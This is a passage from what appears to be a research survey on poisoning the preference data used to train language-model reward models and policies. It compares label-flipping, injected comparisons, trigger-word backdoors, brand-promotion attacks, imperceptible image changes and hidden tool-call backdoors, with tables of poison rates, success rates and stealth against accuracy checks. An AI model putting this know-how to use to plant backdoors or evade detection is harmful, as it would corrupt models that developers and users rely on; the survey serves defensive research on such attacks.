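Ordinary preference data may therefore let flips reinforce one another. The limit for the random group could be far too high, though, because a single pair of near-duplicates can raise μ for the whole group. A large change in the gradient also doesn't guarantee a large change in the parameters. If many comparisons point the same way, the unflipped ones reduce the change.

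Similar vectors also made the exact labels behind a target harder to identify: a search with a limited budget recovered the correct flips more reliably in the low-similarity group. But the trained policies barely changed when the search picked some wrong labels, so an attacker doesn't need to find one particular set. In a smaller test with seven flips among 50 comparisons, the distance between the poisoned and clean policies was about 19 times the typical distance between an attacked policy and its target in these tests.

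These tests can't show how often an attacker could reach a chosen target, because Yang and colleagues first picked which labels to flip and then used the result as the target. Every target was therefore reachable by design. Fifty comparisons can push in at most 50 independent directions out of 768, so an arbitrary target would almost certainly be impossible to reach exactly. The lower bound on the number of flips assumes that flip vectors have a maximum length of 2, but the longest was about 3.47 with β = 1, so the guaranteed minimum for this data is about 42% lower than the formula gives.

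### Why accuracy can miss the damage

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which counts every test pair equally. But policy training favours responses that the reward model overrates, because the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses contains a phrase unrelated to quality. A poisoned reward model adds one point to the score of every response with the phrase and scores everything else correctly. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs contain the phrase, so accuracy can fall by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But with β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and uses it in 96% of its responses. With β = 1, it would use the phrase in only 0.3%, so the damage depends heavily on how hard developers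 optimize the policy.

Kendall's τ has the same weakness when developers average it over many test lists. If one response in a nine-way list moves from last place to first, τ for that list falls from 1 to 0.56. If this happens in one of 500 lists, the average falls by less than 0.001.

Accuracy can also stay the same when the attack affects prompts that the test set leaves out. In the egg example, four flips reversed the order of the tyre answers, but A still scored above B and F above G. A test on egg and oven questions would have found no change in accuracy. But A's predicted chance of beating B fell from 75% to 55%, so comparing the predicted probabilities with honest labels would reveal more than accuracy alone.

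Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a real language model. They flipped 5% of the comparisons to favour longer answers and trained a policy with the resulting reward model.

| Measure | Clean labels | Poisoned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the safer response | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Reward model prefers the longer response | 41.5% | 50.2% |
| Average length of the policy's answers | 63.1 tokens | 85.6 tokens |
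| Policy's answers that a separate model rated harmful | 7.4% | 9.9% |

Safety accuracy fell by only one percentage point, but the policy's answers became 36% longer on average. On the test pairs, the poisoned reward model scored the longer response higher about half the time, so a developer with no clean model for comparison could easily have thought it was neutral on length.

Wu and colleagues use test accuracy to judge whether an attack is stealthy. They argue that even a drop of more than ten percentage points might not arouse suspicion, because a developer could blame it on how often people disagree about preferences.

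A reward metric can also overstate the damage. Both models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* learned the poisoned preference, but the attack succeeded on held-out prompts at most 30% of the time for one and 7% for the other. Developers therefore need to test what the policy writes as well as how the reward model scores existing text.

### How honest data limits the attacker

Because prompts share features, a false preference also affects the model's rewards on new prompts, but the attacker then has to compete with honest labels from those prompts. A linear reward model has little capacity to fit the attacker's target as an exception. In Wu and colleagues' tests on one dataset of product reviews, the attacker had to flip twice as many labels to succeed completely against a linear model as against a neural network, although both models had a clean test accuracy of about 92%.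 The network could presumably fit the false labels with less change to its other predictions.

Shared features can also make side effects unavoidable. Suppose the attacker in the egg example wants E to beat D on tyres without changing the model's predictions about eggs. The weight on steps can't change, so the weight on warnings has to rise above it. To do this, the attacker has to flip four oven labels, which raises F's odds of beating G from 1.5:1 to 4:1. With only these two features, no attack can change the tyre preference without changing the predictions about eggs or ovens. A larger model could avoid these side effects by learning a feature specific to tyres.

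## How few false labels have been enough in experiments?

Most successful attacks in experiments have corrupted between 0.3% and 5% of the preference pairs, usually with little effect on ordinary accuracy. But the lowest rate comes from a single training run on unusually repetitive data, and some attacks at 3% or more have failed almost completely. All of these rates are percentages of preference pairs, because none of the experiments attacked k-way labels.

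The best-known results date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced the language models used in them. Later work has repeated some of these attacks on newer models and found versions of others that need fewer resources.

### Ninety labels for one response

In 2024, Wu and colleagues reported the lowest rate of false labels. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a public dataset whose labels record which of two answers is less harmful. The attacker tried either to promote the response that a clean reward model scored lowest or to demote the one it scored highest, the hardest targets in the dataset. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90 of 30,000, gave a 100% success rate for both aims and barely reduced test accuracy.

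This was a single run because training the model was expensive. The repeated responses mentioned earlier also made the attack easier. The same researchers ran promotion attacks on other kinds of data, with five runs each, and usually needed far more flips.

| Data | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions, LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews, small neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
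| Product reviews, small neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 5% | Over 60% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 10% | About 90% |
| Simulated robots, Reacher and Walker2D | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari video games | 5% | Nearly 50% |

Demotion was somewhat easier than promotion in the robot tasks, and in Hopper it succeeded almost every time with 1% of the labels false. Attackers who didn't know the reward model's architecture did about as well there as those who did. In the robot and Atari tasks, the success rate fell fairly slowly as attackers saw less of the dataset.

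In their 2025 attack on safety accuracy, described earlier, Shi and colleagues used interpretable features inside the reward model to choose which labels to flip. They flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the comparisons, or about 510 to 5,100 labels.

### Teaching a reward model to like a brand

Injection lets an attacker reward content that the original data never favoured. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (*Best-of-Venom*, 2024) tried to make a language model mention one of six subjects, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, positively or negatively. They used another language model, PaLM 2, to write the poisoned replies, which closely resembled the replies that people had originally preferred.

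They poisoned two public datasets. They added 2,000 false comparisons (4.6%) to 44,000 from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and 3,500 (1%) to 349,000 from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset based on Reddit votes. They then trained FLAN-T5 XL, a three-billion-parameter model, as the reward model and tested whether it scored a poisoned reply above the originally preferred one.

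| Dataset | Clean model prefers the poisoned reply | Poisoned model prefers the poisoned reply | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 4.6% injected | 22.2% | 87.8% | 71.8% and 71.8% |
| SHP, 1% injected | 64.7% | 89.8% | 72.6% and 72.7% |

The poisoned models were not trained on this exact comparison. The injected data paired the poisoned replies with rejected replies, or with replies that mentioned the subject in the opposite tone, so the preference carried over to comparisons with stronger replies.

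The two final scores are similar, but the false comparisons added 66 percentage points on HH-RLHF and only 25 on SHP. The clean SHP model already preferred the poisoned reply about 65% of the time, perhaps because PaLM 2 writes more polished answers than people on Reddit do.

### What it takes to change the policy

A poisoned reward model affects users only after a policy is trained with it. Wu and colleagues also trained policies with their poisoned reward models and measured how often the policy chose the target response to a prompt. The rate was 93% with 1% of labels flipped, 93.5% with 3% and 99% with 5%, compared with less than 1% without an attack. They picked the target at random, whereas the reward-model test used the lowest-scoring response, so we can't tell exactly how much policy training weakened the attack.

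Baumgärtner and colleagues trained their policy, FLAN-T5 XXL, with best-of-N. The policy writes 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the policy trains on the picks. They counted an attack as successful if the policy produced the wanted mentions more often each round and did so on at least 10% of prompts after three rounds. By this standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded.

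Positive mentions were much easier to produce than negative ones. For all six subjects on HH-RLHF and four of the six on SHP, the policy praised the subject in at least 95% of its answers. Five of the attempts at negative mentions produced them in 3% of answers or fewer. The most successful attacks would also be the easiest to notice, since a model that praises Coca Cola in almost every answer is plainly broken, even if its reward model passes an accuracy test.

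These attackers also poisoned the examples that the policy imitated before best-of-N began, 2.3% of them on HH-RLHF and 5.1% on SHP. Poisoning these examples matters because a reward model can only pick from what the policy writes. Every attack succeeded when the policy already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its responses. If the 32 responses are independent, a rate of 5.3% gives about an 82% chance that at least one contains the mention. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 3%, so the poisoned reward model rarely has one to pick.

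With one exception, the policy attacks succeeded only when the reward model also preferred the poisoned reply in at least 82.8% of tests. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the policy already mentions fairly often.

The gap between reward model and policy also appears in an older attack that uses a trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) added a secret word to some prompts and flipped the labels so that the harmful answer was marked as preferred. They wanted the trained policy to answer any harmful request containing the word. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) cite this work as showing that the attack easily corrupts reward learning, but they say that changing a policy trained with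 PPO takes a poison rate of 3% to 4%.

### Longer answers, and the choice of labels

Which labels an attacker flips can matter as much as how many. Wang and colleagues showed this in 2023 with the length attack described earlier, run on LLaMA-7B with PPO and the PKU-SafeRLHF data. They compared two ways of choosing which 5% of the labels to flip, both limited to comparisons that the shorter answer had won. One attacker chose among these at random, while the other looked for large differences in length and avoided flips that would greatly change the safety loss.

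| Measure | Clean labels | Random choice | Targeted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the policy's answers | 63.1 tokens | 73.5 tokens | 85.6 tokens |
| Answers longer than the clean policy's | n/a | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Answers that a separate model rated harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Reward model's safety accuracy | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |

The targeted attack increased length by more than twice as much as the random attack and had less harmful side effects. The random attack nearly doubled the share of harmful answers but barely changed safety accuracy. The accuracy figures therefore make the random attack look less harmful than the targeted one, although it was more harmful.

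Kusaka and colleagues repeated the length attack in 2025 with DPO and newer models. They had shown that different sets of flips can produce the same reward function, so they then looked for a smaller set. The next table gives the average increase in answer length over a model trained on clean labels.

| Model and dataset | Increase with 5% flipped | Reduction in flips | Increase with the cheaper set |
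|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, PKU-SafeRLHF | 44% | 13.4% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 29% | 10.6% | 29% |
| Llama 2 13B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 25% | 8.2% | 37% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HH-RLHF | 55% | 30.4% | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B, HH-RLHF | 108% | 29.8% | 87% |
| Llama 2 13B, HH-RLHF | 163% | 20.0% | 127% |

The length attack clearly works beyond the model and training method used in 2023. On HH-RLHF, a method for reducing the number of label flips cut them from 8,040 to about 5,600 for Phi-3.5-mini, but the attack's effect also halved. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reduced attacks were about as strong as the originals or stronger, but they used only 8% to 13% fewer flips. The theory behind the method assumes fixed features and fractional label changes, whereas Kusaka and colleagues trained whole language models on single labels in these experiments.

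There was no saving on a third dataset, which had 3,820 comparisons and so fewer training examples than the models had features. In tests on synthetic data, savings appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

Selection made a larger difference in attacks with a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on 42,537 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data. They added a trigger to some prompts and flipped the labels, choosing these comparisons either at random or by using a copy of the model trained on clean data to find influential ones. GPT-4 then rated the policy's answers to triggered prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. These are the ratings after five passes through the data:

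| Comparisons poisoned | Random choice | Targeted choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a targeted 0.5% of the data, or about 212 comparisons, did as much harm as poisoning 4% at random, but only after repeated training. After two passes, the rating at 0.5% was only 2.09 with targeting, compared with 1.99 for random choice.

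Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO because they needed to poison only 0.5% of the data, while earlier work against PPO needed 4%. But most of that difference comes from how they chose which comparisons to poison. When they chose at random, they also needed about 4% to have much effect on DPO. DPO may still be easier for a careful attacker to poison, since they report that choosing the comparisons with the largest reward gaps hadn't helped in the earlier attack on PPO.

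The attack depends on knowing the model. The most influential 0.5% of comparisons for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with either. The poisoning was also more effective with a smaller β, which lets the policy move further from the reference model during training.

### Attacks without a trigger can need far more

Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison far more of the data when they flipped labels without adding a trigger. In their tests on Mistral 7B, a targeted attack on 25% of the data did about as much harm as a random attack on 50%. Even random flips with a trigger worked much better than targeted flips without one.

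Making a policy harmful on every prompt is difficult because nearly all the honest labels in a harmlessness dataset conflict with that goal. The attacks on length and on single responses also had no trigger, but they succeeded with 5% false labels or less because they conflicted with fewer of the honest labels.

A trigger also requires more access, because an annotator who only picks the better response can't add a secret word to the prompt. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with their "How" trigger, since many questions already began with that word. The poisoned policy gave longer answers than the clean one on 70% of those questions and on 54% of other prompts. The attack worked with label flips alone, although some of the effect may have spread to prompts without the trigger.

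### The same poison rate on 21 models

One model's results are a poor predictor of another's. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 21 language models on the same kind of poisoned data. They modified 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF so that the preferred response mentioned Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration whenever the prompt ended with the trigger "What do you think?" For six of the models, the table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned model mentioned the subject after the trigger than a clean model did.

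| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5b | 3.4 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 3.8 | 1.7 | 77.7 | 40.9 | 31.0 |
| Llama-2-7b | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9b | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13b | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 | 81.9 |

With the same trigger and poison rate, almost all of Llama-2-7b's responses mentioned Trump, but hardly any mentioned Tesla. Larger models were not consistently less vulnerable. The larger Llama 2 model was much less vulnerable than the smaller one, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen models were among the most vulnerable.

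When the trigger was absent, most of the models mentioned the subject about as often as clean ones did, with an average change of less than three percentage points. This measures how well the backdoor stays hidden, but not whether the models became worse at other things.

Fu and colleagues also found a log-linear relationship between the poison rate and the size of the effect, so halving the poison rate doesn't necessarily halve the effect. Some triggers that never appeared in the poisoned data also worked, which makes it harder to find a backdoor by searching the data for its trigger.

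Later results are just as uneven. In the 2026 tests from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, described earlier, poisoning 10% of the pairs did not work very well on either model, though it worked better on one than on the other. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who injects comparisons may need a large poisoned dataset to mislead RLHF.

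### Newer models, and attacks with no false labels

The newest test, from October 2026, uses models that read images as well as text. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, trained Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models with DPO and tried to make them give one particular wrong answer about a type of image. They compared ordinary label flipping with an attack that leaves every label correct and changes only the pixels of the training images, by amounts meant to be too small for people to notice.

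| Wrong answer wanted from Qwen3-VL-2B | Poison rate | Success without attack | Success with flipped labels | Success with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden | 2% | 0% | 83.8% | 79.8% |
| Call a red car blue | 5% | 0.5% | 64.0% | 66.5% |
| Call a red traffic light green | 2% | 1.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Label flipping still works on much newer models at the rates that earlier studies reported. Accuracy on pictures of Biden, blue cars and green lights stayed high. Compared with clean training, accuracy with flipped labels was 3.7 percentage points lower for Biden and higher for blue cars and green lights. Scores on two general tests of image understanding changed little when Jian and Yang used the altered images.

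The altered images worked about as well as the flips, with no false labels: a person would agree with the preferred answer in every poisoned example. The attack would therefore use none of a corruption budget that counts false labels. The attacker needs the model's original weights to design the changes, which is realistic when a developer starts from a public model. Random changes to the images, within the same limit, succeeded at most 2.5% of the time.

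The larger model was again no safer overall. At a 5% poison rate, the red-car attack with altered images succeeded 86% of the time on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 66.5% of the time on the two-billion-parameter version, but the smaller model was more vulnerable in the traffic-light task.

These tasks are narrow and have short answers, so they are probably easier to attack than open-ended conversation. The experiments also use DPO, so they don't test a separate reward model.

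### The attacks side by side

The table below puts the main results together. A dash means that the main results give no figure for ordinary performance.

| Study | Model and data | Poison rate, in pairs | Aim | Result | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA-7B with PPO; PKU-SafeRLHF | 5% flipped | Longer answers | 73% of answers longer | Safety accuracy fell by 1 point |
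| Rando and Tramèr, 2023 | Policy trained with PPO | 3–4% flipped, with trigger | Harmful answers after a secret word | Rate needed to change the policy, according to Pathmanathan and colleagues | — |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA-7B reward model; PKU-SafeRLHF-30k | 0.3% flipped | Promote or demote one response | 100% success in one run | Minimal loss of accuracy |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | Policy trained on that kind of reward model | 1% flipped | Policy chooses the target | 93% success | — |
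| Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024 | FLAN-T5 with best-of-N; HH-RLHF and SHP | 4.6% and 1% injected | Mention a subject in a chosen tone | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded | Reward-model accuracy unchanged |
| Fu and colleagues, 2024 | 21 models with DPO; HH-RLHF | 3% modified, with trigger | Mention a subject | Average rise from under 1 to over 80 points | — |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 2 7B with DPO; Anthropic harmlessness data | 0.5% flipped, with trigger | Harmful answers | Rated 3.4 out of 5 for harm | — |
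| Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025 | Mistral 7B with DPO; same data | 25% flipped, no trigger | Harmful answers | As harmful as 50% random flips | — |
| Shi and colleagues, 2025 | Reward model; about 102,000 safety comparisons | 0.5–5% flipped | Lower safety accuracy | Substantial fall | Chat accuracy almost unchanged |
| Kusaka and colleagues, 2025 | Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 2 with DPO; PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF | 5% flipped | Longer answers | 25% to 163% longer on average | — |
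| Jian and Yang, 2026 | Qwen3-VL-2B with DPO; images | 2% or 5% with false labels | One wrong answer about an image type | 64% to 98.5% success | Accuracy on related images fell by at most 4 points |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks by difficulty, because some studies count flipped labels and others count injected examples, and they measure success differently. Raising one response above the others in a dataset achieves much less than making a policy harmful across many topics.

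### Nobody has attacked genuine k-way labels

None of these attacks used a forged ranking, even where the original data contained several responses to each prompt. Despite its name, Wang and colleagues' RankPoison flips the preference labels on pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues used SHP, which has about nine comparisons per prompt, and treated each comparison as a separate pair. In a second attack, which aimed to make answers less truthful or helpful, Fu and colleagues kept only two of UltraFeedback's four responses to each prompt.

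The closest experiment is the one described earlier, in which *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* corrupted UltraFeedback rankings without a common target. So although we can count how many false pairs a forged ranking creates, no one has measured how much those extra pairs help an attacker.

Three reversed rankings of nine responses might not be enough, even though they contain 108 false pairs and only about 90 flips were enough in the LLaMA-7B test. Those flips involved comparisons close to the target from anywhere in the dataset, while the 108 pairs would concern only three prompts, and many of them might have nothing to do with the target.

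A direct test would train reward models on two poisoned versions of a dataset of complete rankings. In one, the attacker would forge a few whole rankings. In the other, the attacker would flip the same number of implied pairs, spread over many rankings. Both attacks would have the same target. Repeating the test with and without averaging the loss over each ranking would show how much of the difference between the attacks comes from the extra weight of long lists.

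## Why do attacks succeed so far below the proven thresholds?

Attacks that succeed with 1% false labels or less mostly don't contradict the thresholds of one quarter and one half. The thresholds limit corruption at each item or among voters, while the attack percentages are shares of the whole dataset. The thresholds also describe what the best possible method could recover, whereas most attackers had a narrow goal and targeted models trained in the ordinary way.

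### A small share of the data can be most of the evidence

The lowest poisoning rate in the experiments was 0.3% of 30,000 labels, or 90 flips. If only 100 comparisons involved the attacker's target response or others like it, and all 90 flips fell among them, 90% of the relevant evidence would be false.

The figure of 100 is only an illustration, since a neural network doesn't divide comparisons sharply into relevant and irrelevant ones. With 180 relevant comparisons, the false share would be one half, and with 360 it would be one quarter. If thousands were relevant, the false share among them would be small too, and something else would have to explain why the attack succeeds.

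The same arithmetic applies to fixed items. If annotators compare every pair in a list of *n* items, half of one item's edges make up exactly 1/*n* of all edges. An attacker can make that item's score unrecoverable by corrupting those edges. In a list of 1,000 items, this means corrupting 0.1% of all edges and at most one edge at any other item.

The one-half threshold is a fraction of voters, and *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) likewise divides annotators into a faithful and an adversarial population. If 40 annotators split the 30,000 comparisons at random, a dishonest one labels 750 of them, but only two or three of the 100 that matter. To control half of those 100, an attacker would need about 20 of the 40 annotators. In the experiments, the attacker usually chose which labels to flip, which is more like editing the database than bribing an annotator.

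### Changing one order takes less than ruining every score

The threshold theorems concern recovering every score, but an attacker may only need one response to overtake another. How much data the attacker must poison then depends on how close the two responses' scores are.

Leaderboards show how few changes to the data an attack can need, even without a neural network. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for small sets of results whose removal would change first place, then refitted the Bradley–Terry scores to confirm each one. They tested other leaderboards and two sports in addition to Chatbot Arena, whose result is described earlier.

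| Data | Results removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The required share varies by a factor of almost 800, although every ranking uses fixed items and is fitted in a similar way. Rankings were easier to reverse when scores were close. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because expert annotators judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions.

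An attack on a broad target can also succeed with few false labels if the clean comparisons are almost evenly split. Suppose the longer response wins 14,400 of 30,000 comparisons and the shorter one wins 15,600. Flipping 600 labels, or 2%, makes the totals equal, even though every comparison is relevant to the target. The attack on answer length that used 5% false labels probably worked partly because the clean reward model had only a mild preference for shorter answers.

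### Maximum likelihood has no safe level of corruption

Below the one-quarter threshold, the true scores are still identifiable, but an ordinary fit may not find them. Suppose an item is exactly as good as each of 100 opponents whose scores we know. Annotators compare it with each opponent many times, so the honest win shares are all 50%. An attacker changes ten of them to 100%.

A method that picks the score consistent with most edges still recovers the item's score exactly, because 90 edges support it. Maximum likelihood instead matches the average win share, which is now 55%, and so raises the score by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The item overtakes any rival that was less than 0.20 ahead, even though well under a quarter of the edges are corrupted. Reward models use the same kind of loss, so each false label can move their scores a little.

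Noise in honest labels reduces the number of flipped labels that even the best method can tolerate. If 100 single labels bear on a choice between two responses and honest annotators favour the better one 70% of the time, flipping 20 labels produces a 50–50 split. The data would look the same if the other response were better and the attacker had flipped 20 labels the other way, so no method can tell which is better. If honest annotators favour the better response only 55% of the time, five flips are enough. The thresholds for fixed items avoid this problem by assuming many comparisons per pair.

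An attack would contradict one of the theorems only if it satisfied the theorem's assumptions and still defeated the method the theorem covers. The experiments in which attacks succeed at low poison rates don't test this, because they use ordinary reward models.

### Does the share matter, or the number?

A poison rate of 1% means 300 false labels in a dataset of 30,000 and 30,000 in a dataset of three million. Adding clean data means the attacker must insert more false labels if the attack requires a fixed share of the dataset, but it gives no protection if the attack requires only a fixed number.

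For label flips with fixed features, clean evidence against the target makes the required number of flips grow with the dataset. Yang and colleagues' lower bound on that number is proportional to the length of $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the clean loss at the target. Apart from a regularization term, this gradient is a sum over all clean comparisons, so ten times as much data of the same kind makes it about ten times as long. In the egg example, an attacker needed three flips among 20 egg labels to give the tyre answers equal scores. With 200 egg labels in the same proportions, the attacker would need 30.

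The result changes if the clean data says nothing about the target. Suppose an attacker injects comparisons in which the preferred response has one more unit of some feature, and wants that feature to have a weight *w*. Let *M* be the number of clean comparisons that differ by one unit of the feature, with honest labels evenly split. If no other feature differs in these comparisons and the loss includes a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$, setting the gradient to zero gives the number of injections:

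$$N=\lambda w(1+e^w)+\frac{M}{2}(e^w-1)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the clean data. The next table uses λ = 1 and *w* = 3, which gives odds of 20 to 1.

| Clean comparisons | Injections if no clean pair differs in the feature | Injections if 1% of clean pairs do |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 64 | About 1,020 |
| 100,000 | 64 | About 9,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 64 | About 95,500 |

The same attacker thus needs a fixed number in one case and a nearly fixed share in the other.

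### Bounds on steering a whole policy

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* studies how many comparisons an attacker must add to bring the trained policy within a set distance of a target. It assumes linear rewards and an attacker who can write a pair of responses with any feature difference. For RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and single responses to prompts, the number needed is at most

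$$\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2+2\bar n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{\xi_{\max}}\right\rceil,\qquad \xi_{\max}=\max_x\frac{x}{1+e^x}\approx 0.28$$

$\bar n$ is the number of clean comparisons, and $\omega^\dagger$ is the parameter vector of a reward that makes the target policy optimal. If λ and the length of $\omega^\dagger$ are both 1, four added comparisons are enough with no clean data. With 10,000 clean comparisons, the bound rises to about 72,000. The bounds for DPO and for RLHF without the penalty also grow linearly with the clean data.

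These bounds show how many added comparisons are enough, not how many are necessary. Yang and colleagues cite the paper as showing that the number an attacker needs grows linearly with the dataset, but the paper's lower bound doesn't establish that. The lower bound, which covers only DPO, is the number needed with no clean data minus $\bar n$. Subtracting $\bar n$ treats every clean comparison as if it already helped the attacker, so with enough clean data the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out.

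The attack behind these upper bounds also repeats one comparison many times, which a developer could easily notice. An attacker who varied the comparisons to avoid detection might need more of them.

Kusaka and colleagues give a more informative lower bound for label changes with fixed features. Let δ be the list of label changes in a known attack, and let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the feature differences. The projection $P=\Phi^+\Phi$ keeps only the part of δ that affects the fitted reward. Any other attack that produces the same reward must change the labels by a total of at least

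$$\frac{\|P\delta\|_2^2}{\|P\delta\|_\infty}$$

If the changes in *P*δ keep every label probability between 0 and 1, the attacker can use them directly, so the minimum is at most the sum of their absolute values, $\|P\delta\|_1$.

Suppose four comparisons have feature differences of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and all four labels favour the answer with more steps. An attack flips the three labels with a difference of 1. The projected changes then have sizes of 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, so the minimum number of flips needed for the same effect is between 1 and 1.5. Flipping just the first label has that effect, so the lower bound is exact here. If we repeat the dataset ten times and keep the same target reward, $\|P\delta\|_2^2$ becomes ten times as large while the largest single change stays the same. The minimum therefore rises from one flip to ten, which is still a quarter of the labels.

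Kusaka and colleagues also prove that giving a model more fixed features never reduces the number of label changes needed to reach a given target reward, because the changes have to match the target in more directions. If the features can change during training, the guaranteed minimum can be much lower, because the label changes might have to satisfy only one equation instead of one per feature. They consider this worst case too pessimistic, since training may not find the features the attacker needs.

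### Why 250 documents can be enough

The best-known evidence that attacks need a roughly fixed number of poisoned samples comes from pretraining, when a language model learns from a very large collection of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

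The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The amount of clean data made little difference. In a formula they fitted to the results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the dataset size. By that formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could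 fit the same data.

*SilentCall* (2026) used 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B to test whether an AI agent could learn to make hidden tool calls. The backdoor never reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, but it often did with 1,000 or more. Even if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, that number can therefore be large, and it depends on the behaviour and the training settings. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues reduced the number needed from 90 to 20 just by raising the learning rate.

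Clean data had more effect when it came after the poison. In one test on Llama, further training on 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo had learned to answer in German after a trigger. Training it on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened the backdoor, presumably because these examples directly targeted the choice of language.

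If a trigger never appears in clean text, the attacker supplies all the evidence about what should follow it, however large the dataset is. This fits the case in the injection table where no clean pair differs in the feature. However, these models learned from text or example answers, not preferences. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of attacks on later stages of training, including preference learning, didn't test how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data. It is therefore plausible but untested that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough to attack a reward model.

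### Learned features make small poison rates more effective

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses how strong a trigger must be in a small classifier when a share π of one class is poisoned. With fixed features, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$. If the model learns a feature aligned with the trigger, the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger ten times as strong with fixed features, but only about three times as strong with the learned feature.

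The learned feature can make a large difference at low poisoning rates. When 1% of one class was poisoned in simulated data based on images of handwritten digits, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% of the time without it.

Seddik and Seddik present this as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned examples, but the formulas alone don't imply it. If the trigger's strength is fixed, so is the required share of poisoned examples, and the number needed still grows with the dataset. This is because clean inputs in Seddik and Seddik's model vary in every direction, including the trigger's. As variation in the trigger's direction shrinks towards zero, so does the trigger strength required at any given poison rate. A phrase absent from the clean text has close to zero variation.

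### When to expect each pattern

An attack should need to poison a roughly constant share of the comparisons when collecting more honest ones adds evidence against it. Examples include making a model prefer longer answers everywhere or making it harmful on every prompt. If ten times as many honest comparisons were collected, these attacks would need about ten times as many poisoned ones.

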